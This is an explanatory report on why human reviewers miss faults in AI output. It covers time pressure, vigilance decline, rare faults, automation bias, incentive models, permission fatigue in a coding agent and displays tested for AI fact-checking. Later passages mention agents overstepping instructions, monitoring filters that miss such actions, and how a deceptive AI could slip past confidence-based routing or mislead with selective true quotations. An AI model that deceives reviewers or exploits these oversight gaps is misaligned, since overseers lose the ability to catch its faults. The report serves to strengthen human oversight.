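Radiologists can spot some cancers almost instantly. In *Lung lesions* (Oestmann, Greene and colleagues, 1988), four observers looked at chest X-rays from 40 patients with obvious cancers, 40 with subtle cancers and 40 healthy people, for anywhere from a quarter of a second to as long as they liked. They found most of the obvious cancers in a quarter of a second. They did about as well after four seconds as with unlimited time, but missed many of the subtle cancers either way.

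Experienced people lose little by working fast when the important cues are familiar and visible at a glance. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the readers with more experience of brain imaging were faster and more accurate. But rushing experienced readers can still cause errors. In a pilot trial that Whitaker and Cox cite, five radiologists read some abdominal CT scans at their normal pace and others of similar difficulty twice as fast. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 scans to 16 in 60, although one of the five missed fewer at the faster pace. In another trial that Whitaker and Cox cite, nearly all of the 14 radiologists coped with half their usual time and raised fewer false alarms, but they said they couldn't keep up that pace.

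Whitaker and Cox ran a small trial in which 21 student radiographers looked for fractures and dislocations in 30 X-rays. Those with 15 seconds per image were right 83% of the time, those with 30 seconds 78%, and those with no limit 75%. With seven students in each group, these differences could easily be chance. The false-alarm rate was 14% in the fastest group and 27% in the group with no limit, possibly because people with time to spare start to see problems that aren't there. The same may happen in mammography. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports a study in which each extra minute of viewing raised the probability of correctly flagging a cancer by a factor of 1.12. Among very confident radiologists, it also raised the risk of a false alarm on a healthy patient by a factor of 1.42.

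Hospital records are harder to interpret. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which radiologists spent about as long on 27 CT scans they misreported as on similar scans they reported without errors (25.8 minutes against 25.0). The misreported scans may have been harder and needed much more time than they got, so the similar times don't show that speed doesn't matter.

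Code review probably involves both kinds of fault. An experienced engineer may spot a misspelt variable name as quickly as a radiologist spots a large tumour. But a security hole that depends on how three files interact isn't visible at a glance, and the reviewer has to open all three to find it. A rushed reviewer is likely to keep catching the first kind of fault and miss more of the second, so a team that only counts comments per review might not notice the missed faults.

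### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners' work is closer to checking an AI-written report. They read an application, search earlier patents and publications, and decide whether the invention is new and not an obvious step from what already exists. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman used a US Patent Office rule that gives examiners fewer hours per application each time they move up a grade. For applications about artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the study to 23.4 at the highest. For simple tools, it falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2.

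Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 patent examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012, and compared each examiner's decisions before and after promotion. Examiners granted more patents after every promotion. The grant rate rose by 19 percentage points between the lowest and highest grades, or by 10 after allowing for years of experience, compared with an overall grant rate of 68%. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a field, so promoted examiners should not have been receiving better ones.

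Haste led patent examiners to approve applications because the law requires them to grant a patent unless they can give reasons for refusing it. An unfinished search for those reasons therefore ends in a grant. Haste would probably also lead reviewers to approve AI outputs wherever an output goes through unless someone objects.

Examiners cut back most on the check that takes the most work. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents into one argument. Obviousness made up about 45% of the grounds for rejection, and that share fell by five percentage points between the lowest and highest grades. Of the earlier work cited in granted patents, the share found by examiners also fell, a rough sign that they were searching less.

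Nobody has a record of which of a million patents should have been granted, so Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application. Both foreign offices approved 44% of the inventions that had received US patents. The figure was seven percentage points lower when the US examiner was at the highest grade than at the lowest. The extra patents granted by higher-grade examiners were therefore weaker than average, though this doesn't prove that they were invalid.

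Lack of time explains the rise in grant rates after promotion better than laxness does. The last two promotions also give examiners more authority to sign off their own work, which might have made them lax. But grant rates rose after earlier promotions that brought no such authority, and general laxness wouldn't explain why obviousness rejections fell the most. Grant rates also tended to drift down again the longer an examiner stayed at one grade, as if examiners were learning to work within the new time allowance. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that giving every examiner the lowest grade's hours would mean 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year.

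These trained specialists had an average of 19 hours per application and still ran short of time. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) uses this evidence to argue that human review of AI output is substantive only while reviewers have enough hours to give every output the time it needs.

### Slow reviews of AI-made advertisements

More time doesn't always close the gap. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a company checks AI-generated video ads against photographs of the real products. Typical errors include an extra pocket on trousers or a suitcase wheel in the wrong place. Five of the company's reviewers checked 120 fifteen-second ads with an AI's list of suspected problems on screen. Two people, one of them from the first group, later checked 60 of the same ads without the list.

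On those 60 ads, a majority of the assisted reviewers marked the product as wrong in 58% of scenes, while the unassisted reviewers did so in an average of 26%. The assisted reviews also took longer, with a median of 4.1 minutes against 2.9, so the unassisted reviewers might have been hurrying. Agarwaal and colleagues therefore looked at the unassisted reviews that lasted at least 4.1 minutes. In these, the reviewers still marked the product as wrong in only 35% of scenes, compared with 65% for the assisted majority on the same ads.

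If the extra marks were correct, the unassisted reviewers needed something other than time, probably help knowing where to look. They probably didn't lack expertise, since anyone can see a misplaced wheel once somebody points to it.

But some of the extra marks may have been wrong, since these ads had no independent labels to check them against. On a separate set of 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing the AI's output, only 26 of the AI's 56 flags were right, whereas reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its findings about products. The AI may have been right more often in the main study because more of the scenes were faulty, but some reviewers may also have accepted findings that were wrong. The time comparison was exploratory, and the two unassisted reviewers set their own pace, so they may have gone slowly on the ads they found hardest. The result is a good reason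 to doubt that slower reviews would be enough, but it can't show how much a longer time limit would have helped.

### Telling a lack of time from a lack of knowledge

An organisation can find out whether its reviewers lack time or knowledge by giving them items with known faults and setting different time limits at random. Reviewers who lack time will detect more of the faults when the limit is longer, while those who lack knowledge will detect about the same number. The organisation also needs to measure false alarms, in case the extra time has only made reviewers more inclined to flag faults.

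Two time limits are enough for a rough estimate of the ceiling. Let *D*₁ be the detection rate at one limit and *D*₂ the rate at twice that limit. If a reviewer has the same chance of spotting each recognisable fault in every minute, then

ceiling = *D*₁² / (2*D*₁ − *D*₂).

In the earlier example, reviewers find 48% of faults in four minutes and 63% in eight, so the formula gives a ceiling of 70%. The true ceiling is probably higher because real faults vary in how hard they are to spot.

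Reviewers' everyday work also gives signs of whether they lack time or knowledge. Reviewers who lack time use all they have and skip checks they know how to do, as the patent examiners did with obviousness. They find the fault themselves when they review the same item again with no deadline. Reviewers who lack knowledge often slow down without getting any more answers right, as the crowdworkers did when they stood to lose money. They may not understand why something is a fault even when someone shows it to them.

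If a reviewer misses a fault after a long look but recognises it as soon as someone points it out, they need help knowing where to look, and more time or a training course may not be the best way to provide it. The programming reviewers in the experiment by Wen and colleagues may have lacked both time and knowledge. They used most of their ten minutes, but some faulty programs passed every test they wrote, so they might not have found the faults by spending longer on similar tests.

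## What happens to attention when outputs are many and errors rare?

A reviewer with enough time and the right knowledge can still approve a fault through inattention. The risk is greatest when they have hundreds of outputs to check and nearly all of them are fine. People get worse at monitoring the longer they do it, they miss more faults when faults are rare, and they check a machine less closely once they have come to trust it. These effects often occur together, but a remedy for one may do nothing for another, just as a rest break doesn't make faults more common.

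### Long watches

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the laboratory version of their job that he built. Observers watched a clock hand move in regular steps and had to report an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

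Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) acknowledge in *Advances in vigilance research* that, after more than 75 years of work, researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement. In *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement*, Hemmerich and colleagues describe the predominant theory, which is that monitoring is hard work and uses up a limited supply of attention. A rival theory is that people's minds wander. Hemmerich and colleagues also cite recent studies in which people did not lose the ability to see the signal, but became less willing to report one and had more moments when they weren't attending at all.

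Mackworth's double jump was over in an instant, so an observer who looked away could not go back and check. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A code change also stays there until its reviewer moves on. The vigilance experiments therefore apply more directly to watching an AI agent work live than to reading its finished output.

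### Rare faults

People also miss rare things when they can look for as long as they like. Kunar's (2022) *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* summarises a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of an airport-security game spotted 92% of the illegal objects that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

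Kunar describes two mechanisms. When targets are rare, people stop searching sooner, and they also need more evidence before they will say that they have found one. Needing more evidence is partly sensible. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should flag an output when

P(evidence | faulty) / P(evidence | sound) > [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed fault),

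where *b* is the base rate. If both mistakes cost the same, the evidence must favour a fault by more than 1 to 1 when half of the outputs are faulty, and by more than 99 to 1 when 1% are. This caution becomes harmful when a missed fault costs far more than a false alarm and the reviewer doesn't fully allow for that.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less willing to report a target, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The true shift is probably smaller, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects. The measured shift was larger when people were told after every item whether they had been right, perhaps because the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of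 AI outputs seldom get feedback that quickly, so laboratory figures may overstate the shift in their case.

The best evidence from real work comes from a hospital. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, keeping the share of cases with cancer at about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

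Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the base rate. If the radiologists had only become less willing to report a cancer, the standard signal-detection model implies that their false-alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10%, but it fell only to 20%. This suggests that radiologists in the clinic may also have been searching less thoroughly, though the samples are small.

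Not every experiment finds a serious problem. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses of rare targets are hasty responses that people can correct if given the chance. Kunar replies that people still miss rare targets more often after researchers remove these hasty responses from the data. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses even among novices, possibly because the task was easy. Nearly all of this research uses pictures, and reading a report or a program may work differently.

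### Machines that are usually right

Complacency means paying less attention to a task because a machine normally handles it well. In a 2010 review of research on automation, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. An engineer who writes her own code while an agent works in another window is in this position. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it.

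Kunar's earlier experiments with colleagues show how complacency differs from the effect of rarity. Novices looked for cancers in mammograms while software marked suspicious areas. They found more cancers when the software marked the right place, but when it marked the wrong place or nothing, they missed many more than they did without it. Cancers were equally rare in each case, so rarity can't explain the difference. The novices had relied on the software's marks to choose where to look.

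### Why better AI makes careful review dearer

Reviewers may also rationally decide that checking isn't worth the effort. According to the business school publication Knowledge at Wharton, Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that motivating people to oversee AI becomes more expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check costs the reviewer *c* in effort, and the AI is wrong with probability *e*. A reviewer who approves everything unread gets caught only when the AI is wrong. If getting caught costs them a penalty *P*, skipping the check costs *eP* on average. Checking is therefore worth their while only if

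*P* ≥ *c* / *e*.

If *c* is $1, the penalty must be at least $10 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, and $1,000 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that a careful check finds every fault and that every missed fault is later discovered. If a check finds 60% of faults and one in ten missed faults is later discovered, the minimum penalty at the 0.1% error rate rises to about $16,700.

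Few employers can fine someone $1,000 for one oversight, so an employer might instead offer a bonus for each correct output. But if the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a careless reviewer collects that bonus on 99.9% of outputs. Checking raises the chance of earning it by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the bonus must be $1,000 to justify a dollar of effort, and the employer would pay it almost every time. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the expected payment must grow at least as fast as 1/*e* as the AI's error rate, *e*, falls. More elaborate rules based on accuracy may slow that growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors disappear.

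The proof covers pay that depends only on whether the final output is right. A $1,000 bonus for each real fault the reviewer catches would average only $1 per output. But the reviewer might wait months for a payment, and someone would have to establish which faults were real. Yin and colleagues propose planting faults and paying reviewers for catching them. If one output in 20 contains a planted fault, a $20 bonus for catching it makes a check that costs $1 worthwhile, however reliable the AI becomes.

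In these models, reviewers care only about money and effort, but many real reviewers also care about doing the job properly. Bastani and Cachon doubt that professional norms are enough to keep reviewers careful when the AI rarely fails. They expect some organisations to delay adopting better AI, some to do without review and some to choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a similar model in which a better algorithm can make the combined result worse because people stop trying. Doing without review can still be the right choice. If the AI is wrong 0.1% of the time, a $1 check that finds 60% of faults pays for itself only when the average fault costs more than about $1,670.

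### People approving an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which calls the resulting inattention approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%. Neither figure proves that users weren't paying attention, because most commands are safe and approving them is correct. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they evidently read some of what it showed them. But people also reject plans because they prefer a different approach, not only because they find errors.

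The August article describes a more informative experiment. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

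Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the requests with its own automatic check. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline was measured by comparing different people at different points in a session. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so it is unclear whether they had stopped reading or had become less willing to refuse.

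Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it can't explain why about 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early in the session. Some may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", and others may not have understood the command.

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer judging 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult. The simulated reviewer judges perfectly up to a set number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. With that limit set at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer saw every action. When an automatic guard sent the reviewer only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through.

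Turan says that this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about real people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes also looks too optimistic, given how Anthropic's testers performed. If people miss most dangerous commands from the start, showing them fewer requests will help less than the simulation suggests.

### Remedies and their costs

Breaks and rotation address the decline in attention over a watch. Mackworth's observers got worse fastest in their first half hour, so handing over every 30 minutes would be too late to prevent the steepest decline. Shorter turns need more people, or other useful work for the same people between turns. Each new reviewer also has to find out what the agent has been doing, which could take much of a 15-minute turn.

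Feedback may also help, depending on its timing. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that occasional feedback on performance reduces the decline in vigilance. However, feedback after every item seems to make people less willing to report rare targets. Caruso and colleagues found no such effect from summaries after a block of items, though all their data on those summaries came from one publication. Occasional summaries therefore look safer than feedback on every item, and the main difficulty is working out the right answers.

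Sending reviewers fewer outputs, chosen because they look risky, reduces the workload and makes faults less rare. Anthropic's automatic check has a fast first stage that flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a sample of real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Together they flagged only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of the overreaching ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and a person reviews whatever a filter with these error rates flags:

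| | Actions the person sees | Share that are dangerous | Dangerous actions nobody sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 0.1% | 0 |
| First stage only | about 860 | 1.1% | 0.7 |
| Both stages | about 48 | 17% | 1.7 |

With both stages, the reviewer has a manageable job, in which about one item in six is dangerous, but no person sees 1.7 of the dangerous actions. Someone reading all 10,000 actions would have to catch more than 83% of the dangerous ones to do better than a reviewer who caught everything on the filtered list. The miss rate comes from a sample of only 52 overreaching actions, so the true rate could be quite different. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with its filter where a mistake could damage critical infrastructure. Bastani and Cachon suggest directing attention another way, by building AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks so that people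 know where to look.

The remaining option is to show reviewers more faults. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which airport screeners did better on a set of X-rays full of banned items, and continued to do better when the items became rare again. FMLink's *Training with repeated rare events could improve security screening* (2013) reports that in simulated video surveillance, people missed about 45% of threats when two appeared in two hours and 25% when 25 appeared.

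An organisation can plant faults in its AI's outputs so that reviewers see errors more often, which also lets it measure detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search screens of letters for rare targets and mixed in extra screens with planted targets. In one experiment with 32 people, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms. This required 50 extra screens for every 150 real ones. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a study in which bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found planted cases no better than having two people screen each image.

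Simpler measures have mostly failed. Becker and colleagues list studies in which rare targets remained harder to find even when researchers filmed the searchers, made them wait before answering or showed them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal monetary rewards somewhat improved detection of rare targets, but how often a target appeared still mattered more than its reward.

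Planted faults also have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues had people search for both a T and an O but planted only one of the two letters, people got no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes similar to the letter they had seen planted most often. If an organisation plants only the coding errors it already knows about, its reviewers will probably get better at finding those errors but not others.

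## Should reviewers see the AI's verdict, reasoning or evidence?

Many review tools show an AI's verdict on the item being reviewed, sometimes with a confidence score, an explanation or links to sources. This information can help an attentive reviewer find a fault they would have missed, but it can also convince them that a faulty item is sound.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and over-reliance

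Anchoring means staying too close to the first answer one sees. Researchers can measure an AI's influence by the weight a person gives its estimate, which is the share of the gap between their own first estimate and the AI's that they close after seeing it. Someone who first estimates 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 50 has given it a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists gave an AI an average weight of 0.51, and it influenced them somewhat more under time pressure. Giving an AI this much weight can be reasonable, since the average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either, but people may give bad advice as much weight as good advice.

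Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A reviewer who has just read "no problems found" may go through the code looking for reasons to agree.

Both biases can cause over-reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is wrong and the person would have done better alone. Under-reliance is the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of the ideal, in which people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

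Even professionals can rely far too heavily on AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

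The bias can also cause false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 63% of a set of scans as unremarkable without software, but only 23% when software had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Very experienced readers gave that rating equally often in both cases. Nine readers are too few to establish that experience protects against the bias, and the mammogram results suggest that any protection is partial.

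### How a better average can hide worse oversight

Suppose an AI is right with probability *a*. Write *q*₁ for a reviewer's accuracy on items the AI got right and *q*₀ for their accuracy on items it got wrong. Then

average accuracy = *a* × *q*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *q*₀.

If the AI is right 90% of the time, the cases it gets wrong count for only a tenth of the reviewer's average accuracy. Suppose that seeing the AI's verdict raises *q*₁ from 80% to 90% and lowers *q*₀ from 60% to 30%. The reviewer's average accuracy rises from 78% to 84%, even though they correct only half as many of the AI's mistakes. When the reviewer's job is to decide whether the AI's answer is right, *q*₀ is the detection rate, so showing the verdict has made oversight worse. The more accurate the AI is, the less the fall in *q*₀ affects the average.

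### Sending people the cases the AI is unsure about

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both what to show reviewers and which items to give them. They used 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, the company's chatbot. Specially trained fact-checkers had already established which sentences were accurate.

The team built a separate AI fact-checker, which split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained whether they supported the claims and gave a verdict. The team ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. They used the share of attempts that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence.

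The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. The 475 people recruited through Prolific were individually right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of the human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest brought overall accuracy to 89.3%, an example of complementarity, in which people and AI together judge more accurately than either does alone. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the raters could also see evidence the AI had gathered.

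Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off because it worked well on these same sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones. A more serious problem with routing by confidence is that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. About 125 of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes were in sentences that no person would have reviewed, and they account for three-quarters of the mistakes left at 91.3% accuracy. An AI that deceived people consistently would give the same false verdict in every attempt, so this method would treat it as confident.

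Dividing cases between people and AI can still be better than having both work on the same case. In an experiment with 227 radiologists, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) concluded that the best arrangement was to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, rather than too much, and also failed to allow for the overlap between the two sets of information.

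### Ten displays compared

Jain and colleagues then tested which parts of the fact-checker's output would help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared unassisted raters with nine assisted groups, with about 72 people per group. This is how each display affected accuracy on the 280 sentences:

| What the raters saw | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
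| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, with or without a confidence score | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict only | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict, with or without a confidence score | Better | Worse |
| Two full fact-checks arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

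Only search results with quoted evidence clearly raised overall accuracy, from 67.3% to 73.3%. When the AI was right, raters with this display scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unassisted raters. When it was wrong, they scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5%.

Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better where the AI was right, reaching 86% accuracy. But they scored only 69.8% overall, which implies that they were right about 45% of the time where the AI was wrong. They over-relied on the AI despite warnings in the tutorial and on the screen that it could be mistaken, and despite the offer of a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80% accuracy.

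Quoted evidence probably worked best because it saved people the search and left the decision to them. Software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so raters only had to judge whether it was trustworthy and relevant, which is much easier than finding evidence themselves. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking them took less effort than doing the task alone. Jain and colleagues also point out that the AI's evidence may be sound even when its conclusion is wrong. Raters spent longest on unselected search results, which offered neither advantage, and did no better than people without help.

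People did clearly better with evidence than with the verdict and a confidence score or with the pair of opposing fact-checks, but the lead of evidence over the other displays could be chance. People also spent much longer per sentence when they saw evidence, and some of the improvement may have come from that extra time. The AI in this test was meant to help, whereas a misleading one could pick genuine quotations that support a false conclusion, and a check for exact wording wouldn't catch this.

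### The benefit disappears with practice

In a later round with the same pool of raters, seeing evidence no longer made a significant difference to accuracy. Unassisted accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on all 1,918 sentences, and from 67.3% to 74.1% on the 280 difficult ones. The full display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence score, now lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70.0%.

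This also casts doubt on how much the evidence contributed to the 91.3% result. The raters behind that result came from a pool that included people from earlier rounds, while the 89.3% came from the first round. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may have helped. When they compared practised raters, the combined accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without it. Sending people the uncertain sentences was therefore still useful, but the AI's help with those sentences added almost nothing.

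An organisation therefore can't choose a display once and keep it. A display that helps new reviewers may be useless to them a few months later, and a test on crowdworkers may not show how well a display works for experts.

### Assistance on safety tasks

Shi, Jain and colleagues looked for the same benefits in a wider range of tasks in October 2026. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items from eight datasets covering bias, factual questions, lies and unsafe plans. Groups of three unassisted raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3%. But the group was right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which answer to pick could have scored 78.0%.

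The researchers tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers, each with a short reason, in random order and without a confidence score. In the other, Google's Gemini split the question into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| Accuracy, unassisted → assisted | Three suggested answers | Partly filled-in answer |
|---|---|---|
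| Where the AI was wrong | 36.7% → 20.6% | 36.2% → 21.8% |
| Where the AI was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |
| All items | 62.5% → 61.7% | 62.5% → 64.5% |

The overall change is small in both columns, but the raters corrected about 40% fewer of the AI's mistakes. Including the correct answer among the suggestions didn't prevent this. On a lie-detection test, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong and another of its suggestions was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% of the time. They couldn't see which suggestion was the top answer, so perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answers were more persuasive. With the other method, raters often had little left to answer themselves. For example, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts on questions about different cultures.

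These comparisons are observational, so differences between the raters in each group may explain some of the decline. The researchers also used a separate run of each model to determine whether the AI was right on each item, sometimes with web search that the assistant lacked. Raters may therefore have seen advice that differed from the answer used to sort the items. The pattern matches what Jain and colleagues found when they showed people a verdict with reasoning, but the exact size of the decline is uncertain.

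Routing didn't help much either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and rater group. Even the best rule for each combination did on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using whichever of the two sources was better overall. People and AI made usefully different mistakes, but routing likely didn't help because confidence was a poor guide to who was right. A randomly chosen correct answer from Sonnet had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For agreement within the human groups, the figure was only 64%.

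### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting reviewers look things up protects against a wrong verdict. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about surgery, law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and argument, and updated their probabilities. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and updated their probabilities a final time. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and the freelancers knew that it was usually but not always right.

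Reading the AI's answer made people more confident in it. Doing their own research then made them even more confident, even when the answer was wrong. Offering the later participants a $15 bonus per correct answer didn't prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find plenty of support.

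Half of the freelancers also received a list of research questions written by GPT-4 to help them test its answer. They scored 73%, compared with 74% for those without the list. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help a non-expert, so a better list might have worked.

The experiment doesn't prove that seeing the AI's answer caused the misplaced confidence, because on hard questions web pages might also mislead people who hadn't seen it. A separate group of ten people, not randomly assigned, did the research without GPT-4's answer and averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 87.5% and 89.6%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the answer may pull reviewers' accuracy towards the AI's, which would help weak reviewers and hold back strong ones, but ten people are too few to be sure.

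An earlier study was more optimistic. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right on questions of factual knowledge. They suspect that people mostly answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer, a strategy that works only while people know things the model doesn't. Their own experiment tested 192 people on topics chosen to be unfamiliar. Participants scored 71% after talking to a model that scored 75% alone. Showing them arguments for both answers seemed to help where the model was wrong, but gave no clear benefit overall.

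### Wrong grades labelled human or AI

People may also treat the same verdict differently if they think an AI produced it. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) randomly assigned 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and others that an AI had. The grade was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, and others saw work that deserved 2. A list on the screen marked each part as correct or incorrect, so the right grade was easy to work out.

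When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of 1.4 points away from the right grade. The AI label increased this distance by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. For harsh grades, the label's effect was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain.

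Goulas and colleagues think that teachers saw strictness as a sign that the AI was competent. This is doubtful because the teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague whether it was harsh or generous, and they gave these ratings only after grading. The label's effect was also small compared with the error that teachers left uncorrected under either label. The label may not matter at all in other settings. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists thought less of advice labelled as AI but relied on it just as much. Hiding a verdict's source would therefore probably achieve much less than hiding the verdict.

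According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the researchers are developing training for teachers because they don't think telling people that AI can be wrong is enough. The warnings that Jain and colleagues gave their raters support that view.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

The usual remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes a person think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to aviation and medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting one. *AI Watchdog* reports that such steps reduce over-reliance more dependably than explanations do in one-off decisions, but also cites an experiment in which three such steps failed when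 373 participants judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

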